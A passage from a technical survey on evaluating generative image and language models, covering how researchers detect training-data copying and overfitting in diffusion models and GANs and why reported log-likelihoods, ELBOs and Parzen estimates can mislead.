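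The 109 images come from fewer than one prompt in 3,000, far below Somepalli and colleagues' 1.88%, but the two counts measure different things. Carlini and colleagues' definition excludes a copied sofa in an otherwise new room, and their method misses pictures that a prompt produces only occasionally. Somepalli and colleagues' figure includes every image with a similarity score above 0.5, so it is not a count of confirmed copies. They searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, so the figure also leaves out copies of any others. For example, Stable Diffusion reproduced Munch's *The Scream*, but the matching training image was in a larger collection that they did not search. Dividing 1.88% by 0.6% would not give the full rate, because the model trained on the searched images for longer than on most others, and the prompts came from the searched collection.

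### Later measurements and what they leave open

The follow-up *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* addressed both the choice of prompts and the size of the search. It generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 100,000 prompts written by real users and compared each image with about 400 million training images, roughly 40% of the total. It still found copies, including some whose captions did not mention the copied content.

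Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from several newer systems, including Midjourney v4. Webster also described "template verbatims", in which a model reproduces most of a training image but varies part of it. To recognise one, a checker has to retrieve the right training image and mask out the part that varies. Systems trained on deduplicated data also produced template verbatims.

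Much of the detailed measurement since then concerns one model, Stable Diffusion v1.4, from 2022. According to *Finding DoRI* (2025), it was the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that trigger memorized images. Most newer generators have no such list, and their training sets are not public, so outsiders cannot run the lookup.

The best evidence of how much learned features help comes from Majhi and Bagchi's audit of the same Stable Diffusion version. The pixel rule had found copies of only 5 of the 61 memorized pictures in the audit. The usual SSCD rule, which flags a picture if any image generated from its prompts scores above 0.5 against it, found 39. Only one of 2,365 control images, generated from captions of pictures the model had not memorized, passed the same threshold. When Majhi and Bagchi set the threshold from control images and allowed equal numbers of generations,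 they found about 46. Learned features, when used well, therefore remove most of the weakness that the shift experiment exposed in pixel lookups.

In that test the auditors already knew which training picture to check for each prompt, and the task is harder when nobody knows the original. Majhi and Bagchi also audited Stable Diffusion 2, which tends to copy templates shared by many training images. They detected no memorization when they compared each output only with the training image whose caption matched its prompt. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs matched at least one of the 164 candidate images. When they compared the outputs with all the candidates, their test flagged 189 of 197 prompts, although the test's error rate depends on an assumption that their control images do not guarantee.

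A search can also miss copies because it leaves out most of the training set. *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (She, Su and Wang, 2026) used Inception features to check a generator trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, for memorization. The check measured the distance from each of 10,000 samples to its nearest neighbour among only 10,000 of the training images, and among 10,000 held-out images. The two sets of distances were almost the same, with a gap of at most 0.024 between their cumulative distributions, and the paper reported "no memorization signal".

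But MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the comparison included only one in six. Suppose the model copied one sample in seven, with the originals spread evenly over the training set. Only one sample in 42 would have its original among the 10,000 images searched, which would produce a gap of about 0.024. Nothing suggests that She and colleagues' model copies that much, but this comparison could not rule it out. Searching all 60,000 images would make the test about six times as sensitive to copying and would take little computation for images this small.

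## Overfitting that leaves no near copy, and tests with a held-out set

Learned features help a lookup find altered copies, but a model can overfit without copying. Theis and colleagues raised this as a separate problem that is harder to solve than pixel shifts. An overfitted model may produce only a tiny fraction of the plausible images. If none of its images is close to a training image, no distance measure will find a match, and the few samples that people inspect will seem new and varied.

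Suppose a model stores ten versions of each of 50,000 training images, altered so much that a nearest-neighbour lookup can't match them to the originals, and outputs one of these versions at random. It has only 500,000 possible outputs, a tiny fraction of all possible photographs. A held-out log-likelihood would expose this model, since a new photograph would almost certainly have a probability of zero. But nobody can compute the likelihood of a typical GAN, so its samples are the only evidence.

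### How many samples it takes to see a repeat

A viewer could notice the problem only if the same picture turned up twice. Among 100 samples there are 4,950 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/500,000, so 100 samples contain a repeat about 1% of the time. In general, if a model has $N$ equally likely outputs, the chance of a repeat among $s$ samples is about

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{s^2}{2N}\right),$$

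which reaches one half when $s$ is about $1.18\sqrt{N}$. For 500,000 outputs that is about 830 samples. If the viewer also recognises two versions of the same photograph as a repeat, about 260 are enough, because there are only 50,000 photographs.

Theis and colleagues thought that looking at samples could not reveal such a model, because people can look at so few. The square root makes the task easier than that suggests. Nobody can compare the 344,000 pairs among 830 images by eye, but a computer can pick out the most similar ones. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, turned this into a test, which they named after the birthday paradox: by the same arithmetic, 23 people have an even chance of including two with the same birthday. They draw a batch of samples, let a program select the 20 most similar pairs, look for duplicates among those pairs, and repeat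 with new batches. If batches of size $s$ often contain a duplicate, they estimate that the model has about $s^2$ different outputs. (The formula above gives a slightly lower number, about $0.72\,s^2$, when half the batches contain one.)

The GANs that Arora and Zhang tested did poorly. Two trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities produced a duplicate in at least half of all batches of 400 faces, which implies fewer than 160,000 different faces, less than the training set contains. A GAN variant called ALI needed batches of 1,000 to repeat itself as often, which implies up to a million faces, still few compared with the variety of human faces. They also tested a GAN that makes CIFAR-10 images of a requested category. Batches of about 50 cars or 50 frogs had an even chance of containing a duplicate, as did batches of about 500 ships.

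The duplicates did not seem to be copies of training images. When Arora and Zhang looked up the nearest training images on CIFAR-10, even the closest was quite different from the duplicate. A nearest-neighbour figure would not have revealed that the model could make only a couple of thousand different frog images. The lookup used a classifier's features, which can miss altered copies, so some copying remains possible, but the finding of low variety does not depend on the lookup.

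The estimate assumes that all outputs are about equally likely. If a model gave a 10% probability to one image and spread the rest over billions of others, 20 samples would include that image at least twice about 61% of the time, and the test would give an estimate of only a few hundred outputs. The test measures $1/\sum_x q(x)^2$, which equals the number of outputs only when they are equally likely. Arora and Zhang reply that a model with such an uneven distribution has failed anyway.

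The need for a human judge is a bigger limitation. The test did not work on variational autoencoders (VAEs), another kind of image generator, because their faces were too blurry for anyone to tell whether two were the same. The test also needs more samples for models with more variety. A model with a trillion outputs would need about 1.2 million samples for an even chance of a repeat, and a trillion is a tiny fraction of the possible photographs.

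Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, automated the count with a nearest-neighbour lookup. They found the training image nearest to each generated image and counted how many different training images came up. With 1.28 million training images, 50,000 samples spread evenly over the whole set would have about 49,000 different nearest neighbours, and samples spread evenly over half of it would have about 48,100. From this small difference, they estimated the share of the training set that a model would reach if it generated images forever. Even real photographs score low with their features, so they divided each model's score by the score of a set of real images.

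To check the method, whole categories were removed from a set of real ImageNet photographs, and the score fell roughly in line with the share of categories left. In a family of diffusion models, the score rose from 46% for the smallest to 77% for the second-largest, the highest of all the models tested. FID improved only from 3.79 to 2.92 between the same two models, which gives little indication of such a large difference in variety. The 77% does not mean that the model copied 77% of the photographs, since a nearest neighbour need not look much like the sample. A high score also does not show novelty, because a program that output stored training images evenly would get a perfect score.

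### Comparing samples with held-out images

Counting repeats shows whether a model has enough variety, but not whether its samples are closer to its training images than they should be. Held-out images provide a baseline because they show how close new real images usually come to the training set. If the model matched the real distribution, its samples would be about as close to the training images as the held-out images are.

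Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, made this comparison into a statistical test. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from an image $x$ to its nearest training image. The test estimates

$$\Delta = \Pr\big[\,d(\text{generated image}) > d(\text{held-out image})\,\big],$$

the probability that a random generated image is farther from the training set than a random held-out one. The null hypothesis, meaning the assumption that the data may lead one to reject, is $\Delta = 1/2$. Meehan and colleagues interpret a smaller value as copying and a larger one as underfitting, where the samples are too unlike the data.

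With $m$ generated and $n$ held-out images there are $mn$ pairs. Let $U$ be the number of pairs in which the generated image is farther away. The score is

$$Z_U=\frac{U-mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}.$$

If the model matches the data, $Z_U$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so values below −2 are rare. For example, 500 generated and 200 held-out images form 100,000 pairs. If the generated image is farther away in 40,000 of them, instead of the expected 50,000, the score is about −4.1.

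Comparing against a held-out set removes the need for a similarity threshold. It also deals with the blue-sky problem, because held-out skies are close to training skies too. The test is still only as good as its distance measure, so Meehan and colleagues compared images using features from trained networks instead of pixels.

A model may copy in one region and underfit in another, so that the two effects cancel in the total. To prevent this, Meehan and colleagues divided the data into regions of similar images, calculated $Z_U$ in each, and averaged the results into a score called $C_T$. For one VAE trained on handwritten digits, $Z_U$ was −8.54 in one region and +3.30 in another. Larger VAEs had lower scores overall, as one would expect if they overfit more. When Meehan and colleagues made a simple two-dimensional model copy its training points more and more exactly, FID and most of the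 other common measures they tried did not respond.

They also tested BigGAN, an ImageNet generator, on three categories: coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. Its scores were well below zero unless they let it use nearly the full range of its random inputs. With only 50 held-out images per category, they could divide each category into at most three regions, so some copying could still average out within a region.

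Dividing the data into regions does not always prevent this cancelling. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) describes simple models that mixed copies with badly fitting samples. For some of these mixtures, the 2020 test missed the copies even in the region with the most suspicious score, because distant samples offset the close ones. A newer method, which examined each training example separately, detected the copying every time.

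### When a low score does not mean copying

The $C_T$ score can also wrongly suggest memorization, and this error matters more to anyone who wants to accuse a model of copying. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) reports a test on CIFAR-10 models in which researchers replaced the training images in the $C_T$ calculation with test images, which the models had never seen and so could not have memorized. The scores changed little, so something other than memorization was producing most of the signal. The paper suggests mode shrinkage, in which a model produces too many typical images and too few unusual ones. It recommends searching directly for copies with Carlini and colleagues' relative distance, although this takes more work and needs tuning.

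Majhi and Bagchi show the effect in a toy model that cannot copy, because it never sees the training set. They draw 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a standard bell curve in ten dimensions. The model draws 500 points from a bell curve with the same centre but a different width, $s$. When $s$ is 0.7, the model's points cluster near the middle, where the data are densest, so they lie closer to the training points than the held-out points do. $Z_U$ is −9.8, which would count as overwhelming evidence of copying.

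The score reflects a real mismatch between the model and the data, and $\Delta$ really is below one half. This is not a sign of copying, because the model's points are just as close to the held-out points as to the training points.

The same doubt applies to BigGAN's scores. Meehan and colleagues found scores well below zero at settings that limit BigGAN's random inputs, which makes its images more typical and less varied. BigGAN's outputs may have moved towards its training images in particular, but their narrower range could also explain the scores.

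### Relabelling the real images

Majhi and Bagchi propose a different null hypothesis: given the model's samples, it makes no difference which real images were in the training set. This is true of any model that has not overfit, if the held-out images are a random part of the same collection. Such a model may favour typical images, but not because they were in the training set.

The test has four steps:

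1. Calculate some measure of how much more the samples resemble the training images than an equal number of held-out ones. The simplest is the nearest-neighbour fraction, the share of samples whose closest real image is a training image.
2. Put all the real images together and randomly relabel half of them as "training" and the other half as "held-out".
3. Calculate the measure again with the new labels, and repeat this many times.
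4. Work out how often the random labels gave a value at least as large as the true labels did.

With 199 relabellings, for instance, the p-value is one plus the number of relabellings that matched or beat the true value, divided by 200. If the labels make no difference, the true value is equally likely to take any rank among the 200, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. This holds for any measure, distance and number of images.

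In the toy model, relabelling removes the false alarm:

| Toy model | $Z_U$ | p-value after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow ($s=0.7$), no copying | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Correct width ($s=1.0$), no copying | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Too wide ($s=1.3$), no copying | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Correct width, a fifth of the samples copied | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

The $Z_U$ score makes the narrow model, which copies nothing, look like a much worse copier than the model that copies a fifth of its samples. Only the p-values correctly identify the model that copies.

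The same problem occurs with image models. When Majhi and Bagchi relabelled the real images, the average $Z_U$ was often far from zero, the mean of the standard normal. It ranged from −10.8 for diffusion models trained on 200 images to +14.8 for a GAN. In pixel distance, the diffusion samples were closer to all real images than real images are to each other, while the GAN's samples were farther away.

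Relabelling would also help with comparisons that people now judge by eye. For example, She and colleagues found a gap of 0.024 in their check on handwritten digits and treated it as close enough, though it was three times the gap of 0.008 between two sets of real digits. Relabelling would show how often a gap that large arises by chance.

### Overfitting without copying, measured

A small p-value after relabelling means that a model favours its own training images. Whether it also indicates copying depends on the measure. Majhi and Bagchi compared several measures on 29 small image generators trained on some or all of CIFAR-10. They set aside one borderline generator. Of the other 28, four reproduced training images in at least a fifth of their samples, and 24 reproduced essentially none.

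Every measure detected the four copiers, but the measures differed on the other 24. $Z_U$, compared with the standard normal as usual, flagged 10 of them. With relabelling, $Z_U$ flagged 5 and the nearest-neighbour fraction flagged 7. Majhi and Bagchi also tried a count restricted to near-duplicates. They took the number of samples within the copy cutoff of a training image and subtracted the number within that cutoff of a held-out image. The cutoff was a quarter of the typical distance between real neighbours. This count flagged none of the 24.

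The seven models flagged by the nearest-neighbour fraction did tend to produce samples closer to their training images than to held-out ones, which is the overfitting without copies that Theis and colleagues described. The clearest example is a GAN trained on only 50 images. None of its 500 samples was a near-duplicate, but 83.6% were closer to a training image than to any held-out one. The fraction is therefore the better test for overfitting, while the restricted count is better for finding out whether a model gives away training images.

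The restricted count is also better at finding a few copies. Majhi and Bagchi took 500 samples from a model that copied nothing and replaced some of them with slightly noisy copies of training images. With ten copies, the count detected them in all five trials at both noise levels, while the nearest-neighbour fraction needed fifty copies to detect them in most trials. About half of all samples have a training image as their nearest neighbour even without copying, so ten copies raise the fraction by only about one percentage point, which is less than its random variation. Near-duplicates hardly ever occur by chance, so ten of them clearly raise the restricted count.

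But Majhi and Bagchi use the same pixel distance for the restricted count and for deciding which models are copiers, so the score of zero out of 24 is partly built into the design. A model that stored its training images and shifted them by a few pixels could have no near-duplicates by this definition, and they would then count it among the models that reproduce nothing. Relabelling works with any distance, so an auditor could run the test on copy-detection features instead, but we can't tell from these 29 generators how well that would work.

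The result also depends on the cutoff. When Majhi and Bagchi varied it between 0.15 and 0.5 of the typical distance, the count's classification changed for three of six borderline models. At 0.15 it missed a model that copied a fifth of its samples. They recommend a measure that roughly counts how many different training images a model has copied at each cutoff up to a quarter of the typical distance, then adds up the counts. Its results varied less with the cutoff, but it was no better than the simple count at recognising models that don't copy.

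### How copying falls as the training set grows

Diffusion models copied less as their training sets grew. The p-values below come from relabelling with the more elaborate measure.

| Training images | Copies among 500 samples | Different images copied | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 | 0.005 |
| 200 (second run) | 394 | 130 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 | 0.005 |
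| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 (second run) | 6 | 6 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 (trained three times as long) | 24 | 21 | 0.055 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

Copying depends on training time as well as training set size, since a model that trained three times as long on 1,000 images copied more. For that model, the test gave a p-value of 0.055 with held-out images from CIFAR-10's test set and 0.02 with unused images from CIFAR-10's training set, so a borderline result can depend on the choice of held-out images. Unused training images are safer because they are a random part of the collection that the model's training images came from.

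The two models that had trained on the same 200 images copied 128 and 130 of them. If each had copied a random selection, they would have had about 83 copied images in common, but they had 109. Some images are evidently easier to memorize than others.

The zeros at the bottom of the table are weaker evidence than they look, because Majhi and Bagchi compared samples with at most 2,000 training images. That is 4% of the training set for the model trained on 50,000. If one in ten of that model's samples were copies, with the originals spread evenly through the training set, the search would find only two copies on average, and none about one time in seven.

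### Auditing single images

The relabelling test needs held-out images that are a random part of the training collection. Nobody has such a set for Stable Diffusion, so Majhi and Bagchi instead used training images that the model had not memorized. They ran a control test on images generated from ordinary captions. Most measures showed no effect, but $Z_U$ gave small p-values, which suggests that the two sets of real images were not comparable.

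They therefore also audited the 61 known memorized pictures individually. For each picture, they generated typically about 21 images from the prompts that trigger it and took the median of the images' copy-detection similarities to it. They did the same for 300 control pictures, with 12 images each. To get a memorized picture's p-value, they counted the controls that scored at least as high, added one, and divided by 301. They then applied a standard correction for testing many pictures at once, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the flagged pictures below 5%.

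The audit certified 36 of the 61 pictures. A check for false alarms treated 61 of the controls as suspects and compared them with the other 239. Over 20,000 random choices of those 61, the audit certified at least one control in only 0.01% of the choices. Two images per picture were enough to certify about 37 pictures.

Simpler comparisons gave badly wrong results. If an auditor ranks a picture against random pictures by their similarity to the generated images, the test wrongly certifies 596 of 2,365 controls, none of which the model has memorized. The caption describes the picture, so images generated from it will resemble that picture more than they resemble a random one. Another shortcut pools one generated image from each of many control captions and draws from the pool at random. That certifies 47 of the 61 pictures, but only because mixing the captions makes the test underestimate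 how much the controls vary. Some captions consistently lead to images that resemble their source more than others do.

Because it uses the median, the audit tests for pictures that the model usually reproduces. A fixed threshold on the single most similar image flagged nine pictures that the audit did not, and the model typically reproduced these in about 7% of attempts. Using the controls to set a threshold for the most similar image, as described earlier, certifies about 46 pictures.

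This difference affects how well attempts to stop memorization seem to work. Majhi and Bagchi repeated the audit with several published methods for preventing it. Adding random words to the prompt reduced the number of certified pictures from 36 to 11, and adjusting the prompt's internal representation reduced it to zero. With the fixed threshold, the count fell from 39 to 22 for random words and to 21 for the gentler of two versions of the adjustment. For those 21 pictures, about 8% of the generated images still scored above the threshold, so the model no longer copied the pictures routinely, but someone who generated a few dozen images would still have a good chance of getting a copy.

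## How a log-likelihood is obtained, and when the number means nothing

A held-out log-likelihood, when someone can compute it, detects overfitting even if the model's samples include no near copies of the training data. But the number a paper reports as a log-likelihood is not always the log-probability the model gives to the data. Pixel values are whole numbers, and a model built for continuous quantities can get an excellent score on them without learning anything about the images. For many other models, researchers can compute only a lower bound, and the gap between the bound and the true value varies from model to model. For GANs, researchers long relied on an estimate made from samples, which can rank a crude model above the real data.

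### Whole-number pixels and density spikes

An image file usually stores each colour value as one of 256 whole numbers. If a model predicts a probability for each of the 256, those probabilities must sum to one, so its score cannot fall below zero bits per dimension. Many models instead give a density over continuous numbers. The area under a density must be one, but its height has no limit, so a model can put a tall, narrow spike on every whole number.

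Suppose a model knows nothing about images. For every colour value it uses the same curve, made of 256 equally weighted bell-shaped spikes, one on each whole number, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The density at the top of each spike is

$$\frac{1}{256}\times\frac{1}{0.001\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 1.56.$$

Real colour values always fall exactly on a spike, so the model scores $-\log_2 1.56$, or about −0.64 bits per dimension. That appears to beat both the 8.00 of a uniform guess and the 3.00 of van den Oord's best autoregressive network. Making the spikes ten times narrower makes them ten times taller and improves the score by another 3.3 bits, and this can be repeated without limit. Testing on held-out images doesn't prevent this, because their colour values are whole numbers too. The tutorial *Tips for Training Likelihood Models* (2019) notes that even an infinitely large dataset would not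 help.

The usual remedy is to add random noise to the data. For each colour value $x$, the researcher draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and scores the model on $x+u$. The noisy value can land anywhere between two whole numbers, and the narrow spikes cover almost none of that range. On average it lies 250 standard deviations from the nearest spike, and the spike model's score worsens from −0.64 to roughly 60,000 bits per dimension.

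Theis and colleagues show why the noisy score is safe to report. Let $P(x)$ be the distribution of real images with whole-number values, $q$ the model's density and $D$ the number of values in an image. Adding up the density over the unit cube that starts at $x$ gives a probability for that image,

$$Q(x)=\int_{[0,1]^D} q(x+u)\,du.$$

The cubes don't overlap, so these probabilities add up to at most one. $Q$ is therefore an ordinary discrete model, for which spikes bring no advantage. The average score on noisy images satisfies

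$$\sum_x P(x)\int_{[0,1]^D}\log q(x+u)\,du\;\le\;\sum_x P(x)\log\int_{[0,1]^D} q(x+u)\,du=\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x).$$

By Jensen's inequality, the average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. For 1 and 4, the base-2 logarithms average 1, while the base-2 logarithm of their average, 2.5, is 1.32. So the noisy score can make a model look worse than its discrete version $Q$, but never better. In the spike example, $Q$ gives nearly every value a probability of 1/256, since each unit interval contains half of one spike and half of the next. This gives a score of 8 bits, the right score for a model that has learned nothing about the data. The noisy score is much worse than 8 only because the density varies so sharply within each interval. If the density is flat within each cube, the two scores are equal.

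A compression program based on $Q$ stores an image in about $-\log_2 Q(x)$ bits, so the noisy score is also an upper limit on the average length of the compressed file. *Tips for Training Likelihood Models* reports that on CIFAR-10, PNG takes 5.87 bits per value, WebP takes 4.61, and the best model of mid-2019 needed 2.80. The lowest possible average on the 50,000 training images is about 0.005 bits per value, which a model would reach by memorizing them and giving each a probability of 1/50,000, or 15.6 bits per image.

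A negative score can also come from a harmless change of units. Many programs divide colour values by 256 to put them on a 0 to 1 scale. Because the range is 256 times narrower, the density is 256 times higher and the score drops by exactly 8 bits per dimension, so 3 becomes −5. The tutorial therefore advises computing densities on the 0 to 256 scale. Papers on handwritten digits often keep the 0 to 1 scale and report nats per image, so their log-likelihoods are often large positive numbers.

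The score also depends on the choice of noise. A later model, Flow++, learns what noise to add instead of drawing it uniformly, which brings the noisy score closer to the score of $Q$. A model with learned noise can therefore score higher than one with uniform noise even if its discrete version is no better. *Tips for Training Likelihood Models* suggests that researchers train with whatever noise they like but evaluate every model by averaging over many uniform draws per image, which tightens the bound.

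### Models that give only a lower bound

Some models have hidden variables, which make the likelihood hard to compute even before anyone adds noise. A VAE draws a list of random numbers $z$ from a simple distribution, and a network called the decoder turns the list into an image. Many different lists could have produced a given image $x$, so its probability is an average over all of them,

$$q(x)=\int q(z)\,q(x\mid z)\,dz,$$

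which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. A VAE therefore has a second network, the encoder, which takes an image and guesses which lists probably produced it. If $r(z\mid x)$ is this guess, then

$$\log q(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{r(z\mid x)}\!\left[\log\frac{q(x,z)}{r(z\mid x)}\right]}_{\text{ELBO}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(r(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which researchers can estimate by sampling from the encoder. The second term is never negative and measures how far the guess is from $q(z\mid x)$, the correct distribution of the hidden variables given the image. Lai and colleagues note that this term is exactly the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO.

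The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood can worsen a model's score without changing the images it generates. Suppose a model chooses one of two hidden settings with equal probability, and a certain image has a probability of 0.08 under one setting and 0.02 under the other. The image's overall probability is 0.05, a negative log-likelihood of 4.32 bits. Given the image, the two settings have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With an encoder that gets these right, the ELBO also gives 4.32 bits. With an encoder that treats the settings as equally likely, it gives a worse score of 4.64 bits.

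Even one model can have several valid bounds. *The Diffusion Duality* (2025) examines a text model that can be described with either discrete or Gaussian hidden variables, and proves that the bound from the Gaussian description is never higher than the bound from the discrete one. When the data are discrete and the hidden variables are Gaussian, there may be no finite bound, because the loss grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. Researchers avoid this by stopping at a small amount of noise, but *A Unification of Discrete, Gaussian, and Simplicial Diffusion* (2025) points out that they are then bounding the likelihood of slightly noisy data. These bounds are still often close to those of discrete models, which the paper calls paradoxical.

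In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) apply the identity above to diffusion language models. These models start from text in which every token (a word or piece of a word) is hidden or scrambled, and restore it over many steps. The gap depends on the correct distribution of the hidden variables, which differs between models with different hidden variables, and on the kind of approximation used for it. The gap usually can't be computed, so a model with a better ELBO may have a smaller gap rather than a higher log-likelihood. They conclude that ELBOs are unreliable for choosing between models built in different ways.

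Researchers often make such comparisons anyway. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) treats the ELBO as the way to compare masked diffusion models, which hide tokens completely, with autoregressive ones. If one model's lower bound is higher than another model's exact log-likelihood, the first model fits better, but if the bound is lower, either model could fit better. In most of these comparisons, the diffusion model's bound has been lower.

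To settle the question, Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues (2026), in *TUBE*, added an upper bound. The logarithm curve lies below each of its tangent lines, so for any positive guess $\psi(x)$ at the model's probability,

$$\log q(x)\le\log\psi(x)+\frac{q(x)-\psi(x)}{\psi(x)},$$

and the two sides are equal when the guess is right. They tested models that write text in blocks from left to right but fill in each block in random order. The order is the hidden variable. A block of four tokens has only 24 possible orders, so Ivanov and colleagues could average over all of them and get the exact answer. For longer blocks they bracketed it. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, for which lower is better. A comparable autoregressive model scored 17.54.

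| Block length | Perplexity from the usual ELBO | Actual perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 21.36 | 18.46 |
| 8 tokens | 22.18 | between 18.67 and 19.24 |
| 16 tokens | 22.81 | between 18.47 and 19.30 |

The autoregressive model is ahead, but for blocks of four tokens about three quarters of its apparent lead came from the gap in the bound. The ELBO also seems to rank blocks of eight above blocks of sixteen, but the brackets overlap so much that either could be better. Ivanov and colleagues warn that their method may be hard to apply to models that don't work in short blocks, because the guess $\psi$ becomes unreliable when the probabilities are extremely small.

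*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ELBO also describes the wrong procedure. It assumes that a model reveals tokens in random order, whereas leading diffusion language models follow a fixed rule, such as revealing the token they are most confident about first. Such a rule allows only one order for a given text, so the likelihood, which is a sum over orders, has a single term and can be computed exactly. The calculation replays generation, inserting the true token at each step and adding up the log-probabilities of these tokens.

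For the published model with blocks of four tokens, the most-confident-first rule has a perplexity of 19.73, compared with the 18.46 that Ivanov and colleagues found for random order. The same network therefore has different exact likelihoods depending on how it is run. Turok and colleagues also repeated an earlier analysis that had concluded that masked diffusion models need about 16 times as much training computation as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. They got the same figure with the ELBO, but only about 9 times with exact scoring in left-to-right order. Because the order changed along with the scoring method, the gap between the ELBO and the exact likelihood does not explain all of the reduction.

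### Parzen windows and the k-means result

GANs have no encoder, so they don't even come with an ELBO. The early GAN papers fell back on Parzen window estimates, which average small Gaussians centred on the model's samples. If $s_1,\dots,s_N$ are the samples, a test image $x$ scores

$$\log\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{N}(x;\,s_i,\,\sigma^2 I),$$

where the width $\sigma$ is usually the one that does best on a separate set of real images. In practice, according to Theis and colleagues, researchers commonly used only 10,000 samples.

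With unlimited samples and very narrow Gaussians, the Parzen estimate would approach the true log-likelihood. Theis and colleagues tested how quickly it does so by fitting a multivariate Gaussian, whose log-likelihood can be calculated exactly, to 6 by 6 pixel patches of CIFAR-10 images. Even with a very large number of samples, the Parzen estimate remained far from the true value. Whole images have many more dimensions, which makes the problem worse.

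Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, tested whether an inaccurate estimate could still rank models correctly. Their generators were invertible, so the exact density could be calculated by running the network backwards. They trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and scored each result both exactly and with a Parzen estimate from 5,000 samples. The scores are in bits per dimension, so lower is better.

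| Training method | Exact score | Parzen estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.54 | 7.82 |
| Both combined | 4.21 | 7.79 |
| Adversarial, like a GAN | 8.53 | 8.28 |

The exact scores differ by 5 bits, but the Parzen estimates differ by only half a bit and rank the best two models in the wrong order. The adversarially trained network is worse than a uniform guess, which scores 8 bits, but its Parzen estimate is better than its exact score because the Gaussians smooth out the model's distribution.

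The results that Theis and colleagues reported on the handwritten digits of MNIST are stranger. They collected published Parzen estimates and added two of their own, in nats, for which higher is better:

| Source of the samples | Parzen estimate |
|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 |
| GMMN | 147 |
| Early diffusion model | 220 |
| GAN | 225 |
| The true distribution (training images) | 243 |
| GMMN combined with an autoencoder | 282 |
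| k-means | 313 |

A generative moment matching network (GMMN) learns to make samples whose statistics match those of the data, and an autoencoder compresses images into short codes. K-means is a standard method for sorting data into clusters. Theis and colleagues used it to place 10,000 cluster centres among the training images, and their model draws a sample by picking one of these centres at random. It can produce only those 10,000 images, so a test digit that isn't one of them has a density of zero, and the model's true log-likelihood is minus infinity. Yet its estimated log-likelihood was higher than that of every other model and of the real digits.

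The reason is that the Parzen score is higher when samples are close to test images. When one sample is much closer than the rest, the score depends mostly on the distance to that sample. The distance between a real digit and a test digit includes the handwriting quirks of both. A cluster centre is an average of similar digits, so many of the quirks cancel out. In an idealised case where the quirks are independent and the centre has none, the squared distance to the centre is half the squared distance to another real digit. If the width $\sigma$ is then refitted, this halving improves the score by about 35 nats for every 100 dimensions. K-means is well suited to getting a high score because it tries to minimise the squared distances from the data to the nearest centres.

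Statisticians call a score improper if another distribution can score better on average than the true one. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% and a forecast's score is the probability it gave to whatever happened. An honest forecast scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a forecast of certain rain scores 0.70. If the score is the logarithm of that probability, the honest forecast does best. In general, no distribution has a higher expected log-likelihood than the true one, because the KL divergence is never negative. Parzen estimates are improper, so Theis and colleagues advise against them unless the application needs that score. The GAN's narrow win on digits in Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 comparison is therefore weak evidence about which model fits better.

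### Annealed importance sampling

Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, proposed a better way to estimate the likelihood of VAEs, GANs and GMMNs. A GAN's generator turns each list of numbers $z$ into exactly one image, so its density at a test image is either zero or infinite. To get a meaningful likelihood, they added Gaussian noise of a fixed width to the output, as the Parzen method does in effect. The likelihood of a test image $x$ is then the average of $q(x\mid z)$ over random $z$.

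The obvious method is to draw many lists and take the average, which is equivalent to a Parzen estimate. This fails because hardly any lists produce something close to a given test image. If one list in a billion does, a million draws have a 0.1% chance of finding one, so the estimate is nearly always far too low. This is a general weakness of importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution by reweighting samples from another. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) describes how the estimate's variance becomes extremely large when the two distributions overlap poorly, especially in high dimensions.

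Annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal published in 2001, replaces one big jump with many small steps. It uses a series of distributions

$$f_t(z)=q(z)\,q(x\mid z)^{\beta_t},$$

in which $\beta_t$ rises gradually from 0 to 1. At 0 the test image has no influence, and at 1 the distribution favours the lists that could have produced it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a random list $z$ and set its weight to 1.
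2. Raise $\beta$ slightly and multiply the weight by $q(x\mid z)^{\beta_t-\beta_{t-1}}$.
3. Move $z$ a little, using a random procedure that leaves the current distribution unchanged.
4. Repeat until $\beta$ reaches 1.

The final weight equals $q(x)$ on average. Its logarithm is too low on average, by Jensen's inequality again, and the chance that it overestimates the log-likelihood by more than 5 nats is under 1%. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 steps and averaged the weights of 16 independent runs.

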